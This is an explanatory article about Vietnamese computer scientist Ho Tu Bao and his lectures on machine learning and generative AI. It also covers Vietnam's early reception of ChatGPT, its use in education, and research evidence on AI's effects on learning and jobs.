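# Ho Tu Bao on ChatGPT and generative AI in Vietnam

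## Ho Tu Bao and the arrival of ChatGPT in Vietnam

Ho Tu Bao (Hồ Tú Bảo) is a Vietnamese computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which computers build models from data instead of following rules written by people. He spent 25 years at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), and since 2018 he has directed the data science laboratory of the Vietnam Institute for Advanced Study in Mathematics (VIASM) in Hanoi. He also lectures to Vietnamese audiences on artificial intelligence, including generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned from data. Much of the Vietnamese public first encountered generative AI through ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

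### From mathematics to machine learning

Ho was a second-year mathematics student at Hanoi's teacher-training university when he joined the army in 1971, and a year later he was a scout with Division 325 on the Quang Tri front, according to a newspaper profile, Tri thức và Cuộc sống's *GS.TSKH Hồ Tú Bảo* (2026). After the war he went back to his studies. His staff page, JAIST's *Tu Bao Ho*, lists a degree in applied mathematics from the Hanoi University of Technology in 1978 and a research post at the Institute of Information Technology in Hanoi from 1979. In an essay on JAIST's site, *Nghĩ về nghiên cứu và giáo dục ở Việt Nam* (Thoughts on research and education in Vietnam), he recalls a seminar from his last two student years. Hoang Tuy, one of the country's leading mathematicians, ran it on mathematical programming, the search for the best solution to a problem under constraints.

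In 1983 Ho became a doctoral candidate at INRIA, the French national institute for research in computer science. In 1984, while he was still preparing his research topic, he received a letter from Phan Dinh Dieu, a mathematician who helped found computer science in Vietnam. Dieu advised him to move to artificial intelligence if he could, "because that is the future of informatics". Ho quotes this line in his 2025 lecture *AI và Con người* (AI and Humans), on a slide about the pioneers of the field. The slide also includes the first AI book he owned, from Paris in 1984, and a note that he met Marvin Minsky, one of those pioneers, at a conference in Australia in 1996.

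In 1984, artificial intelligence largely meant expert systems. These programs store if-then rules that engineers have drawn from human specialists, and an inference engine chains the rules together to reach a conclusion about a particular case. Ho's first papers are about inference engines, but by 1988 he was publishing on how to generate the rules. The publication list on VNU International School's *Professor, D.Sc. Ho Tu Bao* includes a paper from that year, "Generating rules for expert systems from observations", written with E. Diday and M. Gettler-Summa. It derives the rules from data, so the engineer depends less on questioning an expert. This is a form of machine learning, the field in which he continued to work.

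Ho received his doctorate in 1987, after almost three years of work that produced a learning algorithm called CABRO. The newspaper profile places this research at Paris Dauphine University, but Ho's own account is more reliable. He says he earned the doctorate at Pierre and Marie Curie University and his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, at Paris Dauphine in 1998.

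Back in Hanoi, he and his colleagues built OREST and TESOR, two tools for making expert systems, and in 1989 he wrote an overview of the field in Vietnamese. According to Tri thức và Cuộc sống, some of the software from the groups he belonged to went to the CeBIT trade fair in Hannover in 1990. In November 1990 he made his first trip to Japan, for the first Pacific Rim International Conference on Artificial Intelligence (PRICAI) in Nagoya, where he gave a paper, demonstrated software and discussed collaboration. In 1992 he had a visiting fellowship at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

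### Japan, 1993 to 2018

Ho arrived at JAIST on 8 July 1993 as a visiting associate professor. One slide in his *Nhìn lại 13 năm ở JAIST* (Looking back on 13 years at JAIST) includes a greeting in Japanese that addresses him as the first Vietnamese professor in Japan and expresses the hope that he would be a bridge between the two countries. He reports that between 1993 and 1999 there were six Vietnamese at the institute, including himself, and that it had no cooperation with universities in Vietnam.

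That changed in March 2000, when JAIST signed agreements with Vietnam's academy of science and with the Hanoi University of Science. By the end of 2006, JAIST had awarded doctorates to 25 Vietnamese students and master's degrees to ten. The 29 Vietnamese then enrolled were the second-largest group of foreign students, after 86 from China. More than 50 delegations had come from Vietnam, and JAIST had sent 30 there. Joint graduate programmes in information technology and nanotechnology were to bring more students.

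Ho became a full professor in the new School of Knowledge Science in 1998, and headed the institute's laboratory for machine learning and data mining (the search for useful patterns in large collections of data). Many of his publications are on medical topics, such as patterns in the records of hepatitis patients, genes linked to disease, harmful drug reactions and, in later years, treatment plans derived from electronic medical records. He would now call most of this work analytical AI, meaning AI that classifies, predicts or finds information and knowledge in data.

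He also worked on language. In 2008 he published a survey of the problems of processing Vietnamese by computer and a report on an English–Vietnamese translation system. A 2015 paper describes a Vietnamese treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. The state's register of researchers, VISTA's *Thông tin nhà nghiên cứu KH&CN*, lists "Generative Pseudo-Inverse Memory", which he and five co-authors presented at a leading machine-learning conference in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. So he knew the research on generative models first-hand, though his reputation rests on data analysis and training other researchers rather than on building chatbots.

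In December 2008 he brought PRICAI to Hanoi as one of its main organisers. *PRICAI-08*, an interview from that time by Đại học Quốc gia Hà Nội, opens by describing AI as a research field still very new to Vietnam. Asked how AI had developed there, Ho began with the early 1970s, when a few universities were already teaching it to informatics students.

### Return to Vietnam

JAIST made him professor emeritus in 2018. That year he took two posts in Vietnam, as head of the VIASM laboratory and as scientific director of the John von Neumann Institute, part of the national university in Ho Chi Minh City. He is also a senior adviser to the International School of Vietnam National University in Hanoi. Since his return, he has worked mainly on projects that apply machine learning in different areas of Vietnamese life, according to a short Goethe-Institut biography, *Professor Dr. Ho Tu Bao*. The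 biography adds that researchers, companies and politicians often seek his advice, but names no particular clients or policies. He has also co-written two books on digital transformation, the term government and industry use for reorganising work around data and software. He wrote the first, in 2020, with Nguyen Huy Dung and Nguyen Nhat Quang, and the second, in 2022, with Quang alone. He was still running the VIASM laboratory in September 2026.

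### What ChatGPT was at its release

ChatGPT answered users' typed questions and requests in ordinary prose, in Vietnamese as well as English. It ran on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that can answer questions and write after being trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI made the model in two stages.

The first stage, pre-training, used general text, much of it from the internet. Software cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then received a stretch of text, such as "The capital of Vietnam is", and gave every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An untrained network spreads probability almost evenly across the vocabulary. The training program compared the prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusted the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal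 connections, to make the right token more probable. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. If "Hanoi" gets a probability of 1 per cent, the error is about 4.6; at 90 per cent it is about 0.1. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it, and the procedure can run over hundreds of billions of tokens. To predict well, a network has to pick up grammar, style and many facts. To write, it produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

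The size of the models also mattered. OpenAI's first model of this kind, GPT-1, had about 117 million parameters. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. ChatGPT came from a later version, GPT-3.5.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, fine-tuning, which adjusts a model with a smaller set of chosen examples. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next the model produced several answers to the same request, and people ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network to score answers roughly as people would. Finally the model produced new answers, the second network scored them, and OpenAI used the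 scores to adjust the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This last step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The two training stages explain why ChatGPT was so pleasant to use and why it made things up. Pre-training taught it to produce likely text, and human feedback then steered it towards answers that people preferred. Neither stage included a check against the facts, except when a human judge happened to notice a mistake.

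Dang Minh Tuan, head of the CMC Applied Technology Institute, the research arm of a Hanoi technology company, gave Vietnamese readers a shorter version of this explanation. He told VietNamNet, an online newspaper, that ChatGPT chose words by probability, had no grasp of meaning and was "just like a parrot which speaks as it is trained". Tuan also denied that the program looked up its answers in a database, and the comparison was useful for countering that belief. It is weaker as a description of how ChatGPT works overall, because an LLM composes sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, whereas a parrot repeats phrases it has heard. The comparison also leaves out the human rankings that turned a text predictor into an assistant.

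### The first months in Vietnam

ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, a figure VietNamNet put at the top of an interview in early 2023. By then the Vietnamese press was writing of "ChatGPT fever", although OpenAI did not yet support ChatGPT in Vietnam. *ChatGPT "mở đường" cho đột phá thay đổi* (ChatGPT "opens the way" for breakthrough change), an interview in the bulletin of Vietnam National University in Hanoi (Hồng Hạnh, 2023), mentions that many Vietnamese were curious about the program and looking for ways to access it.

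VietNamNet announced a series of articles on ChatGPT from the perspective of Vietnamese experts and interviewed Dang Thai Hoa, deputy general director of the software company Rikkeisoft and head of its AI business. Hoa doubted that ChatGPT's answers were reliable, and he thought they could not match the depth of a specialist with years in one subject. He warned users against typing in personal information or company data. He even said that businesses could not use ChatGPT in their operations, because it gathered and selected information without analysing it in depth. Yet in the same interview he expected chatbots to do well in marketing, payments and customer service, and he knew of a Vietnamese group already building a voice application, VoiceGPT, on ChatGPT. His objection therefore seems to have been to the product as it stood in early 2023, and he had few doubts about the market.

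Universities also discussed ChatGPT. Hồng Hạnh interviewed Tran Quoc Long, who headed the AI institute at the national university's engineering school, and one of the interview's headings was a prediction that ChatGPT would replace many repetitive jobs. In the same issue, Hoang Anh Tuan, rector of the university's school of social sciences and humanities, discussed teaching. The headline of that piece, Bản tin Đại học Quốc gia Hà Nội's *ChatGPT là áp lực để người thầy thay đổi* (2023), presents ChatGPT as pressure on teachers to move from instructing students to guiding them. Its introduction also calls ChatGPT a "super artificial intelligence", a term researchers reserve for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Readers who had also seen ChatGPT described as a parrot could reasonably have been confused. In HUIT's *Ứng dụng chatGPT một cách hiệu quả và có trách nhiệm* (2023), a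 talk in Ho Chi Minh City on 2 March, a speaker gave lecturers practical advice on using ChatGPT effectively and responsibly in teaching and research.

### Ho's public statements

Hoa, Tuan, Long and the rector spoke from their positions at a company, a corporate laboratory and two university offices. Ho had been writing about AI for Vietnamese readers since 1989. The table lists his main publications and talks on AI for a Vietnamese audience, including two books on the wider digital transformation. Only the two 2025 lectures deal with generative AI.

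| Date | Outlet | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | *Journal of Computer Science and Control* | Overview article on AI and expert systems |
| 2008 | Đại học Quốc gia Hà Nội | Interview on the PRICAI conference in Hanoi |
| 2020 | Information and Communications Publishing House | Book, *Hỏi đáp về Chuyển đổi số* (Questions and answers on digital transformation) |
| 2022 | Information and Communications Publishing House | Book, *Chuyển đổi số thế nào* (How to carry out digital transformation) |
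| 2025 | VIASM website | Lecture, *AI và Con người*, in eight chapters |
| 2025 | Website of the computing school, Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Shorter version of the same lecture, with a second part on science policy |

Neither set of lecture slides lists a day or an audience. The shorter set, Ho's *AI và Con người* for the computing school, contains two timetables, one with 25 minutes for AI and the other with 40, so he probably gave the talk more than once.

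Numbered chapters are unusual in a lecture and suggest the plan of a book. VNU International School lists no book called *AI và Con người* among his works, but its list stops at 2022, so one may have appeared since.

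## How he explains generative AI and its limits

Ho explains generative AI in the two 2025 lectures, placing ChatGPT late in a history that starts in the 1950s. Much of that history concerns the practical difficulty of getting knowledge into a machine. Early AI stalled on this problem, and machine learning provided a way around it.

### What he means by AI

Ho defines AI as making computers able to do things that ordinarily take human intellectual ability, such as perceiving, reasoning, understanding language, solving problems, learning and doing creative work. By this definition, a program that does such work counts as AI regardless of how it works internally. The same slide includes the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to judge a machine by its typed conversation. In Ho's summary, people who cannot tell the machine from a person should regard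 it as "intelligent" (his quotation marks).

He also asks his audience what to call the field in Vietnamese. The usual name is *trí tuệ nhân tạo*, in which *trí tuệ* means intellect, with overtones of wisdom. He offers *thông minh nhân tạo* as an alternative, in which *thông minh* is a more modest word, closer to "clever".

Ho traces AI to two traditions. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, relied mainly on mathematical logic. Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) drew on statistics and optimisation. Expert systems belong to the logical tradition, while ChatGPT is based more on the statistical one.

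### Rules from an expert

On Ho's slides, early AI is reasoning plus knowledge. The reasoning is deduction, which goes from a general rule to a particular case:

- Rule: if A, then B.
- Fact: A.
- Conclusion: B.

In his main example, the rule is a Vietnamese proverb that dragonflies flying low mean rain, so someone who sees them flying low concludes that it will rain. He gives three more rules of the same form: everyone must die, yellow eyes and yellow skin mean liver disease, and if Tiến Linh, a striker for the national football team, comes on, he will score. Everyone does die, but the rule about Tiến Linh is a supporter's hope. Deduction works the same way with all of these rules. If the rule is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, and you can't tell from the reasoning alone.

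Expert systems used rules like the liver rule. An engineer interviews a doctor and writes down that if a patient's eyes and skin are yellow, the patient has liver disease. When a nurse enters both signs for a new patient, the program matches them to the rule and concludes that the patient has liver disease. If it also has a rule that patients with liver disease need a hepatitis test, it recommends the test.

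The rule has exceptions. The yellow colour comes from bilirubin, a pigment that the body makes when it breaks down old red blood cells and that the liver normally clears. People with a healthy liver can turn yellow if their red cells break down too fast, and many newborn babies do so for a week or two. A doctor allows for this without much thought, and may also judge a faint yellow tint by eye without being able to say how. The engineer has to learn every such exception and judgement from the doctor and write it into the program.

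Ho calls this the bottleneck of knowledge acquisition. His slide on it separates explicit knowledge, which people can state, from tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot state, and also lists common sense. A doctor would never think to mention that yellow stage make-up is not a symptom, so a program with only the doctor's rules lacks that information.

### Rules from records

Machine learning works in the opposite direction, using induction to get from many particular cases to a general rule. In both Ho's shorter and longer lectures, the cases are digital medical records, with the words "very many" beside them. He gives no numerical example of the liver rule, but an invented one can show the method.

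Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, and 200 of the patients have liver disease. A program that predicts "no liver disease" for everyone is wrong 200 times. A learning program tests questions that might reduce its errors. "Does the patient have a cough?" doesn't help, because 60 of the 300 patients with a cough have liver disease, the same one in five as in the whole hospital. "Are the eyes and skin yellow?" is better. Of the 100 patients with yellow eyes and skin, 80 have liver disease, compared with 120 of the other 900. If the program predicts liver disease only for the yellow patients, it is wrong 20 + 120 = 140 times.

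It keeps this question and looks for another to ask about the 900. Say that 150 of them have a high level of a certain liver enzyme in the blood, and 90 of these are ill, against 30 of the remaining 750. Predicting liver disease for the 150 as well brings the errors down to 20 + 60 + 30 = 110. The result is a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a prediction, and Ho uses a decision tree to illustrate what machine learning produces. (Real programs usually choose questions by a finer measure than the number of errors.)

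The program has found the same rule as the doctor, and found that it holds in 80 cases out of 100. It has also added a blood test that the doctor may not have mentioned. But a tree with enough questions can fit the peculiarities of these 1,000 patients and fail on the next one. Ho's lectures therefore include cross-validation. In a common version, the program learns from nine-tenths of the records, predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted every record.

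Induction still needs experts, since somebody had to diagnose the 200 patients before the program could learn from them, and Ho's diagram of machine learning still includes expert knowledge. But doctors no longer have to explain how they reach a diagnosis. They only have to make one, which they already do every day. The use of blood tests in the example is also close to Ho's own interests. In the shorter lecture, he gives finding a way to grade hepatitis from blood tests as an example of applied research.

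### Data, algorithm and computer

Ho reduces machine learning to three ingredients: data, an algorithm or model, and a computer. Data may come with labels, such as the diagnoses above, or without them, in which case the program looks for groups or other patterns by itself. According to the University of Science and Technology of Hanoi, he said in a talk there that data science was "the key to digital technology" and that the digital race among nations depended mainly on it.

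He defines a model as a generalised description of some piece of reality. A machine-learning model is a mathematical model with parameters, and the algorithm determines the form of the knowledge it produces. For example, a decision tree produces rules that a doctor can read and dispute, while a neural network produces numbers.

Each artificial neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

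*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*

Ho uses "parameters" to mean mainly the weights and biases. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights and 1,000 biases. Deep learning stacks many layers, and Ho's example is a network that classifies photographs as showing a dog or a cat. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to ears or muzzles. Ho lists this hierarchy as one source of deep learning's strength. He also writes that accuracy and computation rise greatly with the number of hidden layers, though other factors matter. The qualification is needed because very deep networks were often less accurate than shallower ones until researchers found better ways to connect the layers, around 2015.

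An LLM fits the same scheme, with stretches of text as the cases and the next token as the label. Ho does not state this parallel explicitly, but it helps explain why ChatGPT makes mistakes. ChatGPT only produces a likely continuation of the text, rather than deriving a conclusion from rules as an expert system does.

### Analytical and generative AI

Ho divides AI into two branches, analytical and generative. In the shorter lecture, he says analytical AI also "understands" data, and generative AI makes content never seen before. His examples of analytical work include financial forecasts, spotting anomalies and diagnosing illness. His examples for generative AI include music, art, virtual worlds and fashion design.

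In the liver patient example, an analytical model takes a patient's record and gives the probability of disease. A generative model could write a letter explaining the result to the patient, or produce a thousand realistic but fictitious records for students to practise on. The analytical model estimates *p(y | x)*, the probability of diagnosis *y* given record *x*. The generative model learns *p(x)*, which describes how likely different records or letters are, and draws new ones from it.

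A slide in the longer lecture has two captions, "helps create new knowledge" and "helps connect with humanity's knowledge". The first probably refers to analytical AI, which finds patterns nobody had noticed, and the second to generative AI, which lets people draw on what others have written. Ho ends both lectures by saying that AI can connect humanity's intelligence to each person's own.

Ho's division of AI into two branches works better for uses than for programs, because one LLM can belong to both. A user can ask ChatGPT to sort customer complaints or comment on a blood test, which is analytical work, and the network classifies at every step when it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

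### Narrow AI, general AI and agents

Another of his slides lists narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence and AI agents without defining them. Narrow AI usually means a system that does one kind of task, such as grading hepatitis. General AI would match people across the whole range of intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running a program and correcting its own mistakes. The term describes how a system works, so it doesn't belong on the same scale as the other three. A narrow system can be an agent, and Ho's timeline includes intelligent agents long before ChatGPT.

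The term "narrow AI" fairly describes nearly everything Ho worked on in Japan, but it fits an LLM poorly because the same model translates, writes software and answers questions about medicine.

Ho doesn't predict when general AI or superintelligence will arrive. On a slide, he quotes Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead. Elsewhere he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that machine learning may be the last invention humanity needs to make. Bostrom's well-known line is about machine intelligence, which is much stronger than machine learning, so the Vietnamese version makes a larger claim for Ho's own field than Bostrom did.

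### The parrot comparison

Dang Minh Tuan, the engineer who compared ChatGPT to a parrot in 2023, told VietNamNet that it was "just a machine learning model based on probability theory". Ho does not reply to Tuan in his lectures, but he could accept this description apart from the word "just". He also treats ChatGPT as a form of machine learning, and he uses "model" to mean a generalisation from data, so he has no reason to think of ChatGPT as a database either.

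They differ on novelty. Ho defines generative AI as AI that produces things that did not exist before, which is the better description on this point.

The difference between Ho and Tuan is less clear on understanding. Tuan says that ChatGPT has no understanding. Ho includes understanding language among the tasks of AI and uses the verb "understand" when describing analytical AI, but he never argues that a machine understands as a person does. He may be using the normal vocabulary of his field.

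Tuan's reason is that the program picks words by probability. That describes the output, but not what the network computes to get the probabilities right. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. The network had evidently built something like an internal board to predict the moves. Othello is very simple, and the experiment doesn't settle what ChatGPT understands about illness or love. But it does show that "cannot understand meanings" doesn't follow from "based on probability" without a further argument, which Tuan needed to supply.

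### Which limits still hold

Ho advises people to learn what AI can and cannot do, and he includes false information among the risks, but he doesn't list ChatGPT's particular faults in either lecture. VietNamNet had published such a list in 2023, in the article with Tuan's comments. It included false or nonsensical answers, bias from the input data, missing sources and a lack of creativity.

False answers are still a problem in late 2026. *9 chủ đề nhạy cảm không nên hỏi ChatGPT* (Nine sensitive topics not to ask ChatGPT about), a column of tips in the newspaper Thanh Niên, warns that the program still easily gives misleading information on such topics (Đỗ, 2026). The column has no error rate, so it can't show how much accuracy has changed since 2023. Models have become far more accurate on most subjects.

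Bias from data also remains, and Ho's scheme helps explain why. If the 1,000 records came from a liver clinic, a program would learn that yellow skin nearly always means liver disease, and it would wrongly suggest the disease in many healthy babies with yellow skin. Adding more records from the same clinic would not correct this bias.

The complaint about missing sources is much weaker now that ChatGPT can search the web and attach links to its answers. Readers still have to open the links, because a linked page may not support the sentence.

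The claim that ChatGPT lacks creativity has proved wrong. VietNamNet's reason for it, that ChatGPT is not a knowledge database, was always odd, because a database returns only what somebody has put in. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method of the German mathematician Volker Strassen. Language models have become much stronger at mathematics since that announcement.

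The old bottleneck has also eased, because LLMs have picked up a great deal of common sense from text without engineers having to write it down for them. This no doubt includes the difference between jaundice and stage make-up. Tacit knowledge is harder for them to learn. A model can learn a doctor's unspoken judgement if records or images carry traces of it, as the diagnoses did in the liver example, but if nobody has recorded anything, it has no cases to generalise from.

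## Education, work and the risks he names

In early 2023 many teachers feared that pupils would let ChatGPT do their homework. New York City's education department banned the program from school devices and networks that January. Diep (2023) reported on 8 February, in *VinUni to incorporate ChatGPT into educational process*, that VinUniversity, a private university in Hanoi, was instead encouraging students to use ChatGPT for study and research and planned to use it in teaching.

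### The ministry's seminar

Five days later, on 13 February, the Ministry of Education and Training held a seminar in Hanoi on what ChatGPT meant for education. Most of the speakers quoted in Hanoi Times' *ChatGPT is a good assistance for teachers* treated the program as a teaching aid. Ta Hai Tung, a dean at Hanoi University of Science and Technology, said ChatGPT could not think critically or creatively and that teachers had to cross-check its answers. Phung Viet Thang of Microsoft Vietnam thought how well it helped depended on the user's skill.

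Nguyen Bao Quoc, deputy director of Ho Chi Minh City's education department, was more worried. He feared that students who overused AI would lose their problem-solving skills and take less interest in other people, and he called for a framework of digital skills for teachers and students. Ho included both fears in the list of risks he presented two years later.

Hoang Anh Tuan, the rector who wanted teachers to guide more and instruct less, gave an interview on the sidelines. In VNU University of Social Sciences and Humanities' *ChatGPT is the pressure for the Teacher to change* (2023), he complains that students were already searching the internet for answers to their assignments instead of working them out. With a search engine, students still had to find a suitable page and adapt it, but ChatGPT writes an answer to the exact question. Tuan said that nothing could replace the teacher's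 role, and that teachers who did not change would be eliminated.

The deputy minister, Hoang Minh Son, recommended frequent use of ChatGPT and promised further study and changes to the regulations. He also called it "incapable of creating new knowledge". That was a fair description of ChatGPT at the time, but AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result in 2025 showed that it is not true of language models in general.

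### ChatGPT and the graduation exam

In June 2023 Xuan-Quy Dao and colleagues published *Can ChatGPT pass the Vietnamese National High School Graduation Examination?* They gave ChatGPT 1,700 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects, including mathematics, physics, history and civics, and had it write 30 literature essays. It averaged between 6 and 7 out of 10, enough to pass.

Scores varied widely around the average. ChatGPT answered 79.2 per cent of the English questions correctly, but only 58.8 per cent of those in mathematics. In mathematics, it got 83 per cent of the easiest questions right but only 10 per cent of the hardest, which is worse than guessing among four options. These scores are for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and were out of date almost immediately. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a newer OpenAI model, scored 92.4 per cent on the same English questions.

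The result mattered for homework, where pupils answer the same kinds of question unsupervised. It also raised the question of what pupils should still learn to do by themselves. It didn't threaten the exam itself, because pupils can't consult a chatbot in a supervised exam hall.

### What universities should teach

Ho's fullest treatment of teaching is his 2024 lecture *Dạy AI* (Teaching AI), which discusses why and how Vietnamese universities should change the way they teach AI. One slide describes AI as a tool that supports everyone's intellectual work. Another divides the workforce into about 94 per cent who use AI and 6 per cent who make it. Ho's slides on education do not discuss homework or exams.

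Those percentages come from a January 2017 analysis by the consultancy PwC of data from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that collected job advertisements. They predate ChatGPT, and job advertisements are a poor guide to work since then anyway, because a nurse or an accountant may use a chatbot every day without the job description mentioning one. But Ho's argument only requires that users far outnumber makers, which is surely true.

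He counts 308 universities in Vietnam, of which 108 teach information technology, or perhaps about 160 (he adds the second figure with a question mark). That leaves somewhere between 148 and 200 without such a programme. Ho asks whether specialist universities, such as those for transport, construction or medicine, need to teach AI too. His answer seems to be yes, since he proposes four kinds of teaching:

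- a full bachelor's degree in AI
- basic AI for students of information technology
- an introduction to AI for students of other subjects
- a degree in business analytics for students of economics and business

His model curriculum for AI training has 28 subjects, only one of which is generative AI. It starts with linear algebra, optimisation, discrete mathematics and probability, and also includes databases, machine learning, data privacy, AI ethics and philosophy. A student who followed it would understand why a language model produces false statements, and could adapt to whatever replaces language models. Ho gives no syllabus for the third group, students of other subjects, although by his figures they are the great majority.

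Vietnam National University in Hanoi has since planned something close to this third kind of teaching. According to AMSLab's *Đưa AI trở thành môn bắt buộc* (Making AI a compulsory subject), all regular students at the university, starting with the 2025 intake, were to take an online module on digital technology and the uses of AI.

### His advice to users

The last chapter of the 2025 lectures is about living and working with AI. On one slide, Ho advises people to know what AI can and cannot do, use it to improve their own abilities instead of depending on it, and adapt to change while developing new abilities. In the slide's captions, he also recommends asking good questions (he gives the English word "prompt"), using AI intelligently and cultivating human qualities.

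The second piece of advice is the most important for students. Suppose two students are stuck on the same proof. One asks ChatGPT for the solution and copies it. The other writes an attempt, asks ChatGPT where it goes wrong, then fixes it without help. Both hand in a correct proof, but only the second student is likely to manage the next one alone.

Ho made a stronger claim about asking questions in October 2025, when he spoke to more than 500 business students and managers at a seminar of the FPT School of Business and Technology (FSB). According to FSB's own report, *Over 500 Executives Join Professor Hồ Tú Bảo to Explore the Intersection* (2025), he said that "value no longer lies in answers" but in good, new and creative questions.

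This is too strong if taken literally. A correct diagnosis is as useful to a patient as it ever was. Plausible answers are now easy to get, but someone still has to check whether they are correct. Good questions also depend on knowledge. Only a person who knows that healthy newborns can turn yellow will think to ask a program how old the patient is. So students who follow the advice to ask good questions still have to learn the subject, which includes memorising facts.

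### Knowledge as a resource of production

Under the chapter's final heading, "digital mode of production and AI", Ho writes that knowledge, along with data, is also a main resource of production. "Mode of production" is a Marxist term for the way a society organises its work, including who owns the tools and materials. The term was current in Vietnamese politics at the time. In September 2024 the Communist Party's leader, To Lam, had published an article on a "digital mode of production" in which data becomes an important means of production. Ho's "also" suggests that he is adding to that idea by including the knowledge people get from data.

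In Ho's example of grading hepatitis, a hospital's blood tests are the data and the grading rule is the knowledge. Unlike land or machinery, the rule doesn't wear out, and a second hospital can use it at almost no cost while the first keeps using it.

Knowledge of this kind also spreads easily, which makes it a weaker source of income. Once a chatbot can explain the rule to anybody, no hospital gains an advantage by knowing it. Those who hold records nobody else has, or skills nobody has written down, have the advantage instead, as do the companies that own the models. Ho doesn't draw this conclusion, but it connects his remark on production with two of the risks he lists, inequality and an imbalance of power.

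### Nine benefits and nine risks

Ho lists nine benefits of AI: productivity, creating worlds of one's own, a wise assistant, smart education, smart health care, support for creativity, a "bridge of love", the removal of language barriers, and scientific discovery. He doesn't explain the "bridge of love" on the slide. He also lists nine risks without explaining them. The risk groups and examples in the table are not from his slides.

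| Area | Risks on Ho's list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and power | Unemployment and inequality; imbalance of power | A company replaces its call centre with a chatbot, and its owners keep the savings |
| Data | Privacy and confidentiality; information safety and security | An employee pastes customers' records into a public chatbot |
| Content and decisions | Bias and discrimination; false information and manipulation | A hiring program marks women down because the company mostly hired men in the past |
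| Abilities and relationships | Dependence and loss of control; isolation, mental illness and weaker social skills | A pupil can no longer begin an essay without help |
| Responsibility | Ethics and responsibility | A program misses a tumour, and the hospital and the supplier blame each other |

"Dependence and loss of control" covers two problems of very different scale. A person may lose the habit of writing, and a society may lose the ability to correct or switch off systems it relies on. His advice to users helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

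Ho doesn't rank the risks in his lectures. Unemployment and inequality come first on the slide, but the order may mean nothing. He came closest to singling any out at the FPT seminar, where, according to FSB, he stressed ethical, data and dependency risks and urged managers to be vigilant. The school's report doesn't give his reasons, and it doesn't mention unemployment, although his audience included people who make hiring decisions.

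Two quotations on these slides are easy to mistake for Ho's own views. Beside the risks, he quotes the American journalist Sydney J. Harris, who thought the real danger was that people would begin to think like computers. Beside the benefits, he quotes a prediction, which he credits to the chess champion Garry Kasparov, that AI will not replace people, but people who can use AI will replace those who don't. A nearly identical sentence is better known from Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who used it in 2023. The prediction resembles Tuan's warning to teachers, and its claim about jobs can be tested against evidence.

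### Evidence on learning

People still worry about ChatGPT and homework. *Turn off your brain, turn on ChatGPT* (Phan, 2025) starts with an Instagram joke, liked over 159,000 times, that people should eat healthily because future doctors are passing their exams with ChatGPT. Vietnamese pupils are fairly confident about using AI. In a late-2024 survey by the Vietnam Institute of Educational Sciences, over 87 per cent of secondary pupils had at least some understanding of AI. Half said they used it "effectively" and another 17 per cent "very effectively" (SGGP, *Experts urge caution and strategy in Vietnam's AI education push*).

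Studies that ask people how AI has helped them tend to get favourable answers. *ChatGPT integration in Chinese language pedagogy* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studied 350 students and 45 instructors at three Vietnamese universities, and its surveys showed improved motivation in 78.3 per cent. That figure does not measure how much Chinese anyone learned. *Con người học gì khi AI có thể làm thay?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese government's news site, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, points out that people may get better results with AI without learning more.

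*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in Turkey in which nearly a thousand secondary pupils practised mathematics. One group used only their books and notes, another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of the answer. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the book group, and pupils with the hint version scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while the hint group did about as well as the book group.

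This is good evidence for Ho's advice not to depend on AI. It also shows a weakness in the advice, because the pupils who had learned less did not realise it. A warning against dependence is hard to follow if dependence feels like progress. Their mistake also makes the Vietnamese pupils' confidence in their own use of AI less reassuring. In the experiment, the design of the chatbot prevented the harm, and schools can choose that design, though pupils usually don't.

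### Evidence on jobs

Some American data conflicts with the Kasparov line, which suggests that workers are safe if they learn to use AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to track employment after generative AI spread. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Young people are usually quick to take up AI, so a lack of skill with it is an unlikely explanation.

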